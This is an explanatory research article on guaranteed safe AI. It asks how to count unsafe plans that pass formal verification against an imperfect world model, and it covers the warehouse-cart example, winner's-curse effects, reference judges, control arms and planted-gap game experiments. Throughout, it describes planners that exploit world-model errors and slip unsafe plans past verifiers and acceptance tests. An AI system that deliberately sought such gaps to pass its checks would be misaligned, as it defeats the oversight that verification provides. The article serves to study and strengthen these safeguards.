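# Finding a ground truth for counting unsafe plans that pass verification against a world model

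## Why a verified model cannot count its own failures

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling AI systems by proof. What a system proposes to do goes ahead only if a program called a verifier can prove it safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the approach and split it into three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least proves a bound on the probability that it does not. The paper's examples range from driving software to screening DNA synthesis orders. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, and *Foundation World Models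 for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn such models as they interact with their environment.

A planner here is any program that searches for plans that score well and pass verification. V, the verified model, is the model that the verifier uses, and W, the deployment world, is the real setting in which someone would carry out the plan. A certified plan is one that the verifier accepts. Because V is never a perfect copy of W, some certified plans may violate the specification when carried out in W. These are the undetected unsafe plans, and someone who wants to rely on certificates would like to know how many there are.

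A warehouse cart drives toward an obstacle, starts braking 3 meters away, and must stop before touching it. A cart moving at speed v and decelerating at b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. In V the floor is dry and b is 4 m/s², so a cart traveling at 4 m/s needs 2 meters, and the verifier certifies the plan. In W that stretch of floor has ice, which V omits, and b is only 1 m/s². The cart therefore needs 8 meters to stop and hits the obstacle at a little over 3 m/s.

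### What a certificate establishes

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that robots using a broad class of controllers never collide with a stationary obstacle. Their safety condition contains the same v²/2b term as the cart's, plus an allowance for the distance the robot covers before its controller next gets to act. They also note that a proof covers every possible execution of the modeled behavior but "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic."

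Dalrymple and colleagues include this limit in their definition, in which the guarantee holds "with respect to the world model." Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates it with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. One of its standard exercises is about a bouncing ball. The proof still succeeds if the file is renamed from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx, but that does not make any car safer.

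So V cannot be used to count undetected unsafe plans. These are plans that are certified, meaning they meet the specification in V, but violate it in W. If V has to stand in for W, a plan counts only if it both meets and violates the specification in V, which is impossible. The count is zero whether ice covers one route through the warehouse or all of them. More computing power or a better proof method would not change this, because the verifier is already correct about V.

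Certificates that give a probability change this only slightly. If each certificate bounds the plan's probability of failure at one in a thousand, then V predicts at most about one failure per thousand plans, whatever the state of the real floor. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to allow for errors in the model. If there is reason to believe that V is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then a plan of n steps that is provably safe in V should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that comes to 37%. But ε has to come from outside V, and it has to be the error rate on the steps that the planner chooses, which could be much higher than the rate on ordinary steps.

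### Failures that are not the model's fault

A certified plan can also end badly when V is right, because the specification may leave something out. For example, if the specification mentions only the obstacle, a plan can pass even though the cart's load slides off when it stops and injures someone. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A formal stand-in for "harm" can match human judgment well in normal situations but diverge from it under strong optimization.

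The verifier may also have a bug. The soundness of KeYmaera X's proofs depends on fewer than 2,000 lines of its own code, but according to Platzer, the tool calls outside solvers, Mathematica or Z3, to decide formulas of real arithmetic. An error in either solver could in principle lead KeYmaera X to certify a cart that cannot stop even on V's dry floor.

| Where the fault lies | Plan meets the specification in V? | Plan meets it in W? | The cart |
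|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Yes | No | V omits the ice |
| Specification | Yes | Yes | The load falls off, which no rule forbids |
| Verifier | No | Usually no | An arithmetic bug passes a cart that cannot stop on a dry floor |

This section covers only faults in the world model, though experience with verified software shows that the other two kinds also occur. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, quotes the abstract of an analysis of three verified systems for coordinating several computers. Code review and testing found 16 bugs, all caused by violated assumptions on which the verified parts relied. Faria (2017), replying in the same thread, adds a passage that places the bugs in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer" that joins verified code to the rest of the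 machine. More than eight months of searching found no bugs in the verified protocols.

The proofs were correct, and the problems came from their assumptions. For a plan that someone will carry out in the physical world, the largest assumption is probably V.

### Why search makes model errors worse

A rare error in V might seem tolerable. Suppose twenty routes lead to the cart's destination. Fifteen are long and dry, and five are short but pass a cold store, where the floor ices over. V records the ice on four of the short routes and omits it on the fifth. The verifier certifies the cart only at 2 m/s on recorded ice, where it can still stop within 2 meters at that speed. It certifies 4 m/s on any floor that is dry in V.

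A person who picks a route at random ends up on the unrecorded ice one time in twenty. A planner that looks for the fastest certified plan does much worse, because the fifth short route is the only short one that is dry in V. If the planner draws ten routes at random and keeps the fastest, it ends up on the ice 40% of the time. With fifty draws, it ends up there 92% of the time, even though V is unchanged. The number of candidates a planner tries is one measure of optimization pressure, or how hard it searches.

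A planner exploits V when it selects plans because V is wrong about them, and it can do this without representing the error. The planner in the example compares travel times and has no representation of ice. A planner that did represent the error could presumably find routes V is wrong about in fewer tries, but the count of undetected unsafe plans would include those from both planners.

Statisticians call the same effect the winner's curse. The top result in a noisy comparison tends to owe part of its position to luck, and so does a result that clears a pass mark. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers proposed changes that each do harm of size e, measured by a test whose random error has a standard deviation of e. The error averages zero over all such proposals, but about 1.53e in the proposal's favor among those that pass by measuring as improvements. Verification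 against V is also a pass mark, but V's errors are fixed rather than random. Retesting will often expose a candidate that passed a noisy test by luck, but V will certify the icy route every time it is checked.

High average accuracy is not much protection either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, designed so that no policy could improve employment over random assignment. They then applied a standard method from the literature, which fits a predictive model, optimizes the assignments against it, and uses model predictions to estimate the benefit. This produced estimated gains of around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published estimates for the real problem, using methods of this kind, ranged from 22% to 75%. The optimizer had picked assignments whose predicted quality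 exceeded their true quality, and an evaluation that relied on the same predictions could not correct for that. The study measured employment rather than safety, but the same mechanism applies to safety.

Harder search need not produce more unsafe plans. In the warehouse example, the ice missing from V is on a short route. If it were on one of the long routes instead, a strong planner would avoid it and a random driver would still hit it occasionally. Errors that make V too pessimistic, such as a record of ice that has since melted, keep the planner away from safe routes and only slow it down. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, over large sets of policies, an imperfect model will almost unavoidably rank some pair in the wrong order, but a wrong ranking need not involve a safety violation. One has to measure how often it does for a particular V and planner.

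### Models that err on the safe side

The count would be zero in W as well as in V if V were built as a conservative over-approximation, which allows every outcome that W can produce. If the verifier then proves that none of V's outcomes is unsafe, nothing unsafe can happen in W. V can still be wrong about a great deal, as long as its only errors are to allow outcomes that W cannot produce.

For the cart, V could allow any braking power from 1 to 4 m/s² on every route. The verifier would then reject all plans at 4 m/s and certify the cart at 2 m/s, without a map of the ice. Mitsch and colleagues verified a similar model for slippery terrain. It multiplies the braking power by a factor Δ between 0 and 1, so the stopping distance becomes v²/(2bΔ). A Δ of one quarter gives the 8 meters that the cart needs to stop on ice from 4 m/s. Their proof holds for any such Δ, but it doesn't establish the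 right value for a given floor. If the true factor is one eighth, the cart needs 4 meters to stop even from 2 m/s, and it hits the obstacle despite having a valid certificate.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for over-approximation only "if feasible." Their formal definition allows it by letting the world model return a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than one. For something as hard to predict as human behavior, the world model could list a class of possible behaviors, and the verifier would have to check the specification against each.

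Control engineers call a model "reachset-conformant" if its reachable set, the set of all outputs it could produce at a given time, contains that of the real system at every time step and in every test case. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) explains that the real system then cannot produce any output that the model rules out. Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real floor, so engineers have to use measurements instead. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* notes that finitely many measurements can check containment for those samples but cannot prove it in general.

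A cautious model may also lead the analysis to reject a safe system because, as *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) points out, an over-approximation may include bad states that the system could never reach. In the warehouse, every cart would travel at only 2 m/s, even on dry floors. Whoever builds V therefore has a reason to make it less cautious.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest reachable sets that still contain every recorded measurement. They tried this on a car-brake test bench, with eight test cases that used the same braking command but varied the temperature and included wet and corroded surfaces. The probability that a new case falls inside the model's predictions is, on average, at least 1 − p/(m + 1), where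 p is the number of parameters fitted and m the number of test cases. With ten parameters, a guarantee of 99% would take 999 test cases. Lützow and colleagues say that eight are too few for a useful guarantee, and that the guarantee extends only to new cases that are exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that they arise in the same way.

A plan that a planner has picked out of thousands for its high score arises differently from a scheduled bench test. Counting the unsafe plans that pass verification would test whether V allows for everything that can go wrong on the plans a planner selects. If the share of undetected unsafe plans stays near zero as the planner searches harder, there is some reason to keep trusting certificates when a stronger planner arrives. If the share climbs, a good safety record with a weak planner is little evidence that a stronger one will be safe.

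It would be better to learn this before deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs and handing over to a backup when V looks inaccurate. Platzer describes monitors that are proved correct and compare real behavior with the verified model. For example, a real ball fails the monitor for the bouncing-ball model, which assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Such monitors are useful, but if one detects ice only when the cart brakes on it, the cart has few options left.

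### Candidates for a second judge

Counting failures therefore requires checking the certified plans again against a reference, R, that is not V. The ideal reference would be W itself, but certificates are supposed to prevent unsafe plans from being carried out in W.

One substitute is a truth that the experimenter fixes in advance by writing a complete model of the warehouse, deleting a patch of ice from it to make V, and using the complete model as R. Another is a higher-fidelity simulator, which might compute tire grip from temperature and load where V has a single number for the brakes. A third is a held-out model, which a separate team builds without reference to V and keeps from the planner. It may be no more accurate than V, but one hopes that its mistakes are different. Platzer cautions that turning to more models does not settle whether a proof applies to the real system, since each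 model needs its own justification. This objection applies to both the simulator and the held-out model. A physical testbed, such as a small cart on a deliberately iced floor, is less exposed to it, but the testbed is still not the warehouse, and each run takes time and may wreck a cart.

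## Defining the count before running the experiment

Two people can agree on the outcome of every trial in an experiment and still report different failure rates. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that search for actions using a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what each action leads to. One task was to get through a door between two rooms. They gave a planner 148 problems, with 30 rounds of search on each, and ran its current plan in a simulator after every round. The final plan failed on 90 problems, or 61%. On 64 of those, the planner had found a working plan in an earlier round but later replaced it with one that failed. Tian and colleagues calculate an "adversarial rate" of 52% by dividing the 64 by the 122 problems that the planner solved in at least one round. Dividing by all 148 problems would give 43%.

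All three figures are correct, but someone who chooses among them after seeing the results can make the planner look better or worse. A count of undetected unsafe plans leaves even more room for this.

### Plans, families and policies

The simplest unit to count is the single plan. But in the warehouse, a planner that varies the cart's speed in tiny steps could produce hundreds of certified plans for the one route with unrecorded ice. Each would count as an undetected unsafe plan, even though all come from the same error in V. One could instead group similar plans into families and count each family once.

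Counting kinds of failure instead of individual failures can change which method comes out ahead. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) compared methods of searching for scenarios in which an automated driving system fails. In one scenario, where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, a search that used a statistical stand-in for the detailed simulator found an average of 164 failures per run, while a search that used only the detailed simulator found 76. *SimFusion* then grouped the failures into clusters by features such as speed and closest distance. The search with the stand-in had reached 11% of the clusters, and the search with only the detailed simulator had reached 60%.

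Counting plans is better for estimating how often something will go wrong, while counting families is better for estimating how many separate errors V contains. But counting families requires additional rules, such as how many failures make a family. Sorokin and colleagues set the minimum cluster size at three failures for one driving system and six for the other, so a kind of failure that appeared only once or twice would not form a cluster.

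A third unit is the policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation at this level, as a wrong ranking of two policies. Policies are the natural unit for a system that replans as it goes, but replanning can hide errors in V. A cart that is slowing too gently may replan and steer away in time, and the episode then counts as safe. Tian and colleagues point out that most benchmarks report success with replanning, which does not show how often a single search ends in a bad plan. Recording the individual plans seems sensible even when the goal is to judge the policy.

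### Which plans to divide by

If V certifies one plan per route, 5% of the certified plans in the warehouse are unsafe, yet the planner that draws fifty routes carries out the unsafe one 92% of the time. Anyone deciding whether to let the cart drive needs the 92% figure, which describes V together with a particular planner. The 5% figure, which describes V alone, is still useful because it shows how many errors there are for a better planner to find.

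The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns against mixing such numbers. It says that a "constraint violation rate" has no stable meaning until one specifies the constraint, the time horizon, the denominator, the reference distribution and how to interpret the confidence level. It also notes that a model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on the plans that a planner selects.

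The time horizon is easy to overlook. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners on a simulated navigation task. With the larger safety margins, about two thirds of the violations happened in the first 300 steps of an episode, so a count that stopped there would miss the rest. It would also favor one planner, whose violations came later (median step 234, against 154 to 179 for the others).

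### Plans that fail only some of the time

Suppose the floor ices over on 3 mornings in 100 and is otherwise dry. A plan to drive across it at 4 m/s then fails 3% of the time. Whether the plan counts as unsafe depends on what the specification tolerates, and Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rule that people often confuse. A limit on expected cost restricts the average over many runs, so it can allow a few severe accidents. A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation. A per-trajectory rule applies to each individual run. This plan satisfies a chance constraint set at 5% but violates one set at 1%. It also violates a per-trajectory rule that no run may end in a collision.

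The threshold also determines how much testing R requires. The icy plan ends safely in 97% of runs in a perfect reference, so an experimenter who runs each plan once will pass nearly all plans of this kind. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan fails less than one time in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about three million runs for a thousand plans.

Another option, which requires fewer runs, is to count violations instead of unsafe plans. Running each plan once gives an unbiased estimate of how many violations would occur if someone carried out every plan once. But the count would be about 30 both for a thousand plans that each fail 3% of the time and for a thousand plans of which 30 always fail and 970 never do. Under a 1% limit on the failure rate, the first set contains a thousand unsafe plans and the second contains 30.

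### Carrying a plan from V into R

A plan written for V may lack values that R requires. The cart's V contains a position, a speed and a braking power. A more detailed R might also require the weight of the load, the temperature of the tires and the delay before the brakes respond. Someone has to supply those values, and their choice may affect the verdict.

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, had to solve several versions of this problem. They looked for crashes between a car and a pedestrian in a simple simulator, then tried to reproduce them in a more detailed one. In one case, the simple simulator moved in steps of half a second and the detailed one in steps of a tenth of a second, so they repeated each action five times. In another, the simple simulator rounded every variable to one decimal place. They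 took only its actions and ran those in the detailed simulator to get the full states.

Transferring actions is usually safer than transferring states, because a list of states may not determine what the machine does. The models that Tian and colleagues studied predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five actions connect the same two states. On a two-room navigation task, a network given only the two states could recover the sum of the actions almost perfectly, but it predicted the individual actions no better than their average would. If the cart's plan were only a list of positions five steps apart, R could fill in either gentle braking throughout or hard braking at the end.

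Variables that have no counterpart in V are harder to set. For the cart's load, one could use a typical weight, draw weights at random from the warehouse's records, or search for a weight that makes the plan fail. Each choice gives a different count, and the last will give the highest. Koren and colleagues let their search alter sensor noise that the simple simulator did not contain, which is appropriate for finding failures but would inflate an estimate of how often they occur. Their method also accepts a failure in the detailed simulator that is only similar to the original. Counting this way would mean calling a plan unsafe because a similar plan crashes.

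A mismatch in translation can look like an error in V. Sorokin and colleagues ran a pilot study to check that trajectories lined up across their simulators, so that they could attribute differences in outcome to the simulators' fidelity. Similarly, one could run some slow, easy plans in both V and R and check that the cart stops in about the same place.

### Judging the same plan or planning again

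Once the translation works, one could either use R to evaluate the plan that the planner found using V, or have the planner search again with R in place of V. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on when an agent should trust its world model, separates these two experiments. What it calls certification keeps the policies fixed and evaluates them in every world that the evidence leaves plausible. Attribution reruns the planner with the true model and compares the result with what the planner did before.

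Counting undetected unsafe plans requires the first kind of comparison, in which a plan that passed in V is tested in R. In the warehouse, R contains the ice missing from V, and the plan to cross it at 4 m/s fails there, so it counts as one undetected unsafe plan. If the planner instead searches again with R, it will pick a different plan, perhaps the same route at 2 m/s, which passes because the verifier has already checked it against R. Counting failures among such plans gives zero, as it did in V, because each plan is tested against the same model used to verify it.

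Planning again measures something different, the loss caused by V's errors. Zhu and colleagues write the total shortfall as A + W. (Their W is a number, not the deployment world.) A is what the planner would still lose with a perfect model, and W is the further loss from using the imperfect one. W can be negative, since a wrong model sometimes leads a limited planner to a good action by accident. W can also be large even when the model's error is small. Zhu and colleagues construct a planner that switches from the best action to a worthless one because of an arbitrarily small error in one predicted reward.

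They also prove that watching the system in operation cannot separate A from W. In their example, the agent has three actions, but its planner considers only the first two. The model predicts that all three are worthless, so the planner takes the first, which really is worthless. The third would always have succeeded. If the second would have succeeded too, the loss is due to the model. If the second would have failed, the loss is due to the planner, which never considered the third. The agent's record is the same in both cases, however long it runs, because it only tries the first action.

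Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) also use a re-planning comparison in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They train a robot controller on simulators with randomly varied masses and friction, then measure the "optimality gap" between its score and that of the best controller found by optimizing again. They use the gap to help decide when to stop training. But it measures lost performance, and a cart that breaks a safety rule may lose none.

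Wang and colleagues report that the studies they examined establish no single protocol for comparing a model's verdicts with an independent judge's on the same plans. They recommend one but note that nobody has validated it across the literature. It starts from a single initial state, fixes the set of candidate plans, and evaluates every plan both in the learned model and in an independent simulator or controlled testbed. The results should separate plans that the model wrongly rates safe from those it wrongly rates unsafe, because only the first group, the "false-safe" plans, should be counted here.

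Even a good result on such tests leaves four problems open, according to Wang and colleagues. The definition of the hazard may be wrong, as with the cart's falling load. The model and the judge may share a bias. The candidate set may lack something important, such as a safe maneuver that the planner never proposes. A simulator used as the judge may not match reality. Missing candidates also matter for a count because next year's planner may propose routes that this year's never tried.

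### What R's own errors do to the count

R will sometimes mislabel a certified plan. N is the number of certified plans, and p is the share of them that are unsafe in W. Sensitivity is the share of the unsafe plans that R labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of the safe plans that R labels safe.

| | Unsafe in W | Safe in W |
|---|---|---|
| R judges it unsafe | Caught: N × p × sensitivity | False alarm: N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) |
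| R judges it safe | Missed: N × p × (1 − sensitivity) | Correctly passed: N × (1 − p) × specificity |

The experimenter sees only R's verdicts, so the observed count is the sum of the top row. Its expected value is

N[p × sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity)].

Sorokin and colleagues filled in a table of this kind by running 592 driving scenarios in both a detailed simulator and a simpler one. If the detailed simulator is treated as the truth, the simpler one gave the right verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Most of this agreement came from scenarios in which nothing went wrong. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, and the simpler one missed most of the failures that the detailed one found. Overall agreement is therefore a poor way to judge a reference for counting failures.

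Now suppose a weak planner and a strong planner each produce 1,000 certified plans. R's specificity is 0.99 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.8 on the weak planner's plans and 0.3 on the strong planner's.

| | Weak planner | Strong planner |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe plans | 20 | 60 |
| Unsafe plans that R catches | 16 | 18 |
| False alarms | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Expected count from R | about 26 | about 27 |
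| Unsafe plans that R misses | 4 | 42 |

The number of unsafe plans has tripled, but the count has only risen from 26 to 27. Random variation alone would shift a count of this size by about five, so the rise is too small to detect. If R's sensitivity had stayed at 0.8, the count would have been about 57. An experimenter who assumes it did stay at 0.8 will conclude that harder search is harmless, even though the number of unsafe plans that both V and R miss has risen from 4 to 42.

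### Why sensitivity can fall as search gets harder

R's sensitivity can vary with the cases it is applied to, so it should not be measured once and treated as fixed. Medical researchers have learned this about diagnostic tests. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes how the same test performs differently in different groups of patients. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* gives one reason: sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in the people tested, so a test that reliably finds advanced cases may miss mild ones.

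The same can happen with plans. Suppose that V omits both ice and spilled oil, and that R includes the ice but not the oil. R then catches every plan that fails because of ice and none that fails because of oil. If 16 of the weak planner's 20 unsafe plans fail because of ice and 4 because of oil, R's sensitivity is 0.8. If 18 of the strong planner's 60 unsafe plans fail because of ice and 42 because of oil, it is 0.3. R is the same in both cases, but its sensitivity is lower for the strong planner because a larger share of that planner's unsafe plans fail because of oil, which both R and V omit.

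It could do so without any access to R. V may be most optimistic where measurements are scarce, and R's builders may have had no more measurements there than V's builders did. Access to R makes the problem worse. If engineers use R to screen plans, or to find and repair errors in V, the remaining errors are increasingly those R cannot detect.

Harder search also uses up safety margins. On V's dry floor, a cart at 4 m/s stops in 2 of the 3 meters available. A planner that looks for the fastest certifiable speed will choose nearly 4.9 m/s, which needs almost all 3 meters. If the real brakes deliver 3.9 m/s² instead of 4, the slower cart still stops in time, but the faster one needs about 3.08 meters and hits the obstacle. R can catch this only if its value for the braking deceleration is accurate to within about 2%. Catching the cart that slides for 8 meters on ice takes much less precision.

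A reference that relies on V's own predictions is an extreme case. Tian and colleagues tested whether scores based on a model's predictions could distinguish failed plans from successful ones, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The plan's predicted cost scored 0.51 on one task and 0.55 on another. The best other prediction-based score reached only 0.63. The planner had searched for plans with good predicted futures, so those futures looked about equally good whether or not the plan worked.

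A little evidence suggests that judges do worse on cases produced by a search. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when their two simulators would agree. In the emergency braking scenario, its recall (sensitivity) was 0.97 in cross-validation but 0.72 on scenarios found during the search. For the other driving system they report, recall fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. They audited ten scenarios per configuration, so the drop may be partly noise.

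Sensitivity will hold steady if R's mistakes are unrelated to whatever makes a plan attractive in V, the violations do not get smaller, and nobody uses R to select plans. It can even rise if the strong planner converges on a single large error that R handles correctly. In the original warehouse, where the only omission is ice and R contains it, R catches every unsafe plan at any level of search. It is safest to measure sensitivity separately for each planner, using plans whose true status is known, for instance from a few physical runs. Those runs can also be used to correct the count.

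### Counts that come from false alarms

R can also flag plans as unsafe when none are. If all 1,000 plans are safe and the specificity is 0.99, R will still flag about 10. Specificity can change with search for the same reason that sensitivity can. A strong planner's safe plans often have thin margins, and a reference that slightly underestimates braking force will wrongly flag many of them. If specificity drops from 0.99 to 0.96, the count rises from about 10 to about 40, which would look like strong evidence of exploitation even though every plan is safe.

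This matters more when unsafe plans are rarer. If 2 plans in 1,000 are unsafe and R has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99, R will flag about 12 plans, about 10 of which are safe. Reporting a dozen failures without examining each flagged plan would be misleading.

### The control arm

Suppose that R were perfect and found 60 unsafe plans among 1,000 certified plans from a strong planner. That would show that V is wrong about 6% of those plans, but not that the planner had exploited V. Perhaps V is wrong about 6% of everything it certifies. Checking this requires a control arm of certified plans for the same tasks, chosen at random or with very weak optimization. If 60 in 1,000 of those are also unsafe, the failures are ordinary model error. If only 20 are, the strong planner's 40 additional unsafe plans need another explanation, and exploitation is the obvious candidate.

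*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* shows how a control can change the interpretation of a result. It tested whether a planner that follows gradients through the model might exploit the model's errors, by comparing the predicted return of each executed plan with the actual return. At the shortest planning horizon, the gradient-based planner was too optimistic by about 2.05, which might have looked like exploitation on its own. But every planner tested was optimistic by nearly the same amount, up to 2.19, including those that search by random sampling. The paper found no evidence that combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did. However, the sampling planners were also optimizing against the model, so they could have been exploiting it just as much. A control arm of unoptimized plans would have helped to settle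 that.

A good way to build a comparison arm is to take the planner's candidates before it scores them, verify them, and draw at random from those that pass. The two arms then differ only in how plans are selected. R should evaluate both with the same translation rules and the same number of runs per plan, preferably without anyone knowing which arm a plan came from.

Random plans may still differ from optimized ones in ways that have little to do with exploitation. Optimized plans tend to be faster, and at higher speeds even a small error in V can cause a collision. A second control, using random plans that match the optimized ones on speed, can test how much speed matters. In the warehouse, V certifies sixteen routes at 4 m/s: the fifteen long ones and the short one with unrecorded ice. A random choice among them is unsafe about 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the planner that draws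 fifty routes, so speed explains very little of the difference.

The control arm also removes some of R's errors. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms, the expected difference between the two counts is

N × (difference in p) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and most of the false alarms cancel. With 60 and 20 truly unsafe plans, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99, R would report a difference of about 32 instead of 40. That is an underestimate, but it points the right way. If R's accuracy differs between the arms, the cancellation fails. The counts of 26 and 27 could have come from exactly such an experiment, with the weak planner as the control.

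Testing several levels of search is better than testing two. When Tian and colleagues ran the plan after every round of search on a task with a door, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the plans kept scoring better under the model. Failure in that experiment meant missing the goal, not breaking a safety rule. An experimenter who compared only the first round with the eleventh would have concluded that more search helps. The decline varied across the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner the team tested. Two never went on to fail a problem they had solved, while the worst later failed 68% of those it had solved.

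## Fixing the truth by construction: removing a known rule from the verified model

In the planted-gap design, the reference makes no mistakes because the experimenter defines the world. The experimenter writes a complete model, deletes one rule from a copy, and uses the copy as the verified model V. The complete model serves as both the reference R and the world W, so R's sensitivity and specificity are 1, and the certified plans it classifies as unsafe are exactly the undetected unsafe plans.

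The warehouse example works this way, with one patch of ice missing from V. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did something similar for reward models in 2022. They treated one learned model as the "gold" truth, optimized against an imitation of it, and tracked how the gold model's score changed.

### A board game with one rule missing

The closest published experiments use games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies code world models, which are programs a language model writes to represent the rules of a game. A conventional planner then uses the program to look ahead. The usual acceptance test plays random games and accepts the program if it predicts every transition correctly.

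The main experiment used a small chess-like game on a 5×5 board, which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak: if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Without the tiebreak, such a game is a draw. The tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 games between random players, or about 2.5%, because they usually lose a general early, but it decided about half of the games between competent planners.

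A planner whose model lacked the tiebreak then played 2,400 games against the same planner with the complete rules. Its win rate, counting draws as half a win, was 0.404, compared with 0.495 when both sides had the complete rules. The difference of 0.091 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117) is the "play cost" of the missing rule. Omitting the tiebreak barely affected prediction accuracy. The incomplete model was right about at least 98% of the states its planner visited, because few of them involved the tiebreak.

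The model in that comparison was written by hand so that it differed from the truth in only one rule. Aguilar Martín also ran the full process, in which GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from a rulebook that omitted the tiebreak. For ten of them, the random games used in the acceptance test included one that the tiebreak decided, and none of those programs reached 100% accuracy. Of the other ten, nine passed at 100%, and one failed because it got the basic game wrong. The nine had a play cost of 0.154, higher than the hand-written model's 0.091, probably because programs written by a language model contain other small mistakes.

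### The chance that a test misses the rule

Aguilar Martín combines the two parts of the problem in a formula:

danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N

Here r is the probability that the rule comes up in one random game, and N is the number of random games in the acceptance test. Each game misses the rule with probability 1 − r, so all N miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. Danger is the expected loss from using whatever passes the test.

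With the limit at 100 moves, r is 0.0253, so a test of 40 games misses the tiebreak with probability 0.9747^40, or about 0.36. Multiplying this by a rounded play cost of 0.12 gives the danger of 0.043 in the paper's table. The measured play cost of 0.091 would give 0.033. Testing 80 games reduces the table's figure to 0.015.

Raising the move limit makes the tiebreak rarer in random games. At 60 moves, it decides 11% of them, and a 40-game test almost always catches the omission, so the danger is 0.001. At 140 moves, it decides 0.7% and the danger is 0.092, about three quarters of the full play cost. The table uses the same play cost for every limit. This assumption is roughly plausible because the share of games in which the planner reached the limit stayed between 18% and 28% as the limit rose from 30 to 100 moves, while the share for random players fell from 44% to 7%.

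Aguilar Martín also proves an upper limit on how much the incomplete model can lower the win rate. If the planner runs twice with the same random seed, once with the complete model and once with the incomplete one, the two games are identical until the planner first queries its model about something the incomplete model gets wrong. The win rates therefore cannot differ by more than the probability that this happens during a game. The same argument applies to the rate of safety violations.

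Aguilar Martín built another game, Beacon, to show how far a test and a planner can diverge. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. In each of eight rounds, each player must choose the one move that is safe for their type, and any other move loses immediately. Finally, each player guesses the other's type, which is easy to work out from the other's moves. Two players moving at random both survive to the guess in about one of every 65,000 games. The planted error leaves the model's inference about the opponent correct until the final round, then reverses it.

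The model failed 0 of 8,156 checks in an acceptance test of 2,000 random games. The planner using it then lost all 1,200 games against an opponent with a correct model. When both sides had correct models, every game was a draw. Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by the same kind of planner using the true model. This time the model failed 4 of 8,190 checks and was rejected. One game was enough because a competent planner always reaches the final round.

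If a model passes 2,000 random games, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% of random games touch an error. We can infer little from this about a planner whose games touch the error every time. Adding a game from a reference planner is a remedy, but that planner needs a true model, which nobody has outside an experiment like this one.

### Planners that drive into a missing wall

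The sequel, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), moves from board games to simulated machines. It uses a cart that earns a small reward for standing far to the left and a larger one for standing far to the right. A wall blocks the way to the larger reward, but the planner's model omits the wall. At each step, the planner tries about 200 action sequences in its model, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again.

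The planner drove the cart into the wall and kept pushing in all 20 episodes at each of seven wall positions. With the wall at position 8, it earned 0.02 per episode, compared with 17.77 for the same planner with the complete model. Replanning did not help because every new plan came from the same wrong model. The result was the same for a pendulum whose model omitted a stop, at all six stop positions. In a third task, a vehicle moved across a plane with two round sticky patches that its model omitted. It got stuck at the edge of a patch and earned nothing in any of nine layouts.

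These tasks also allowed a direct check of the formula's (1 − r)^N. With the cart's wall at position 8, it predicts that 66.2% of acceptance tests with 40 random runs will miss the wall, and 66.7% of 300 such tests did.

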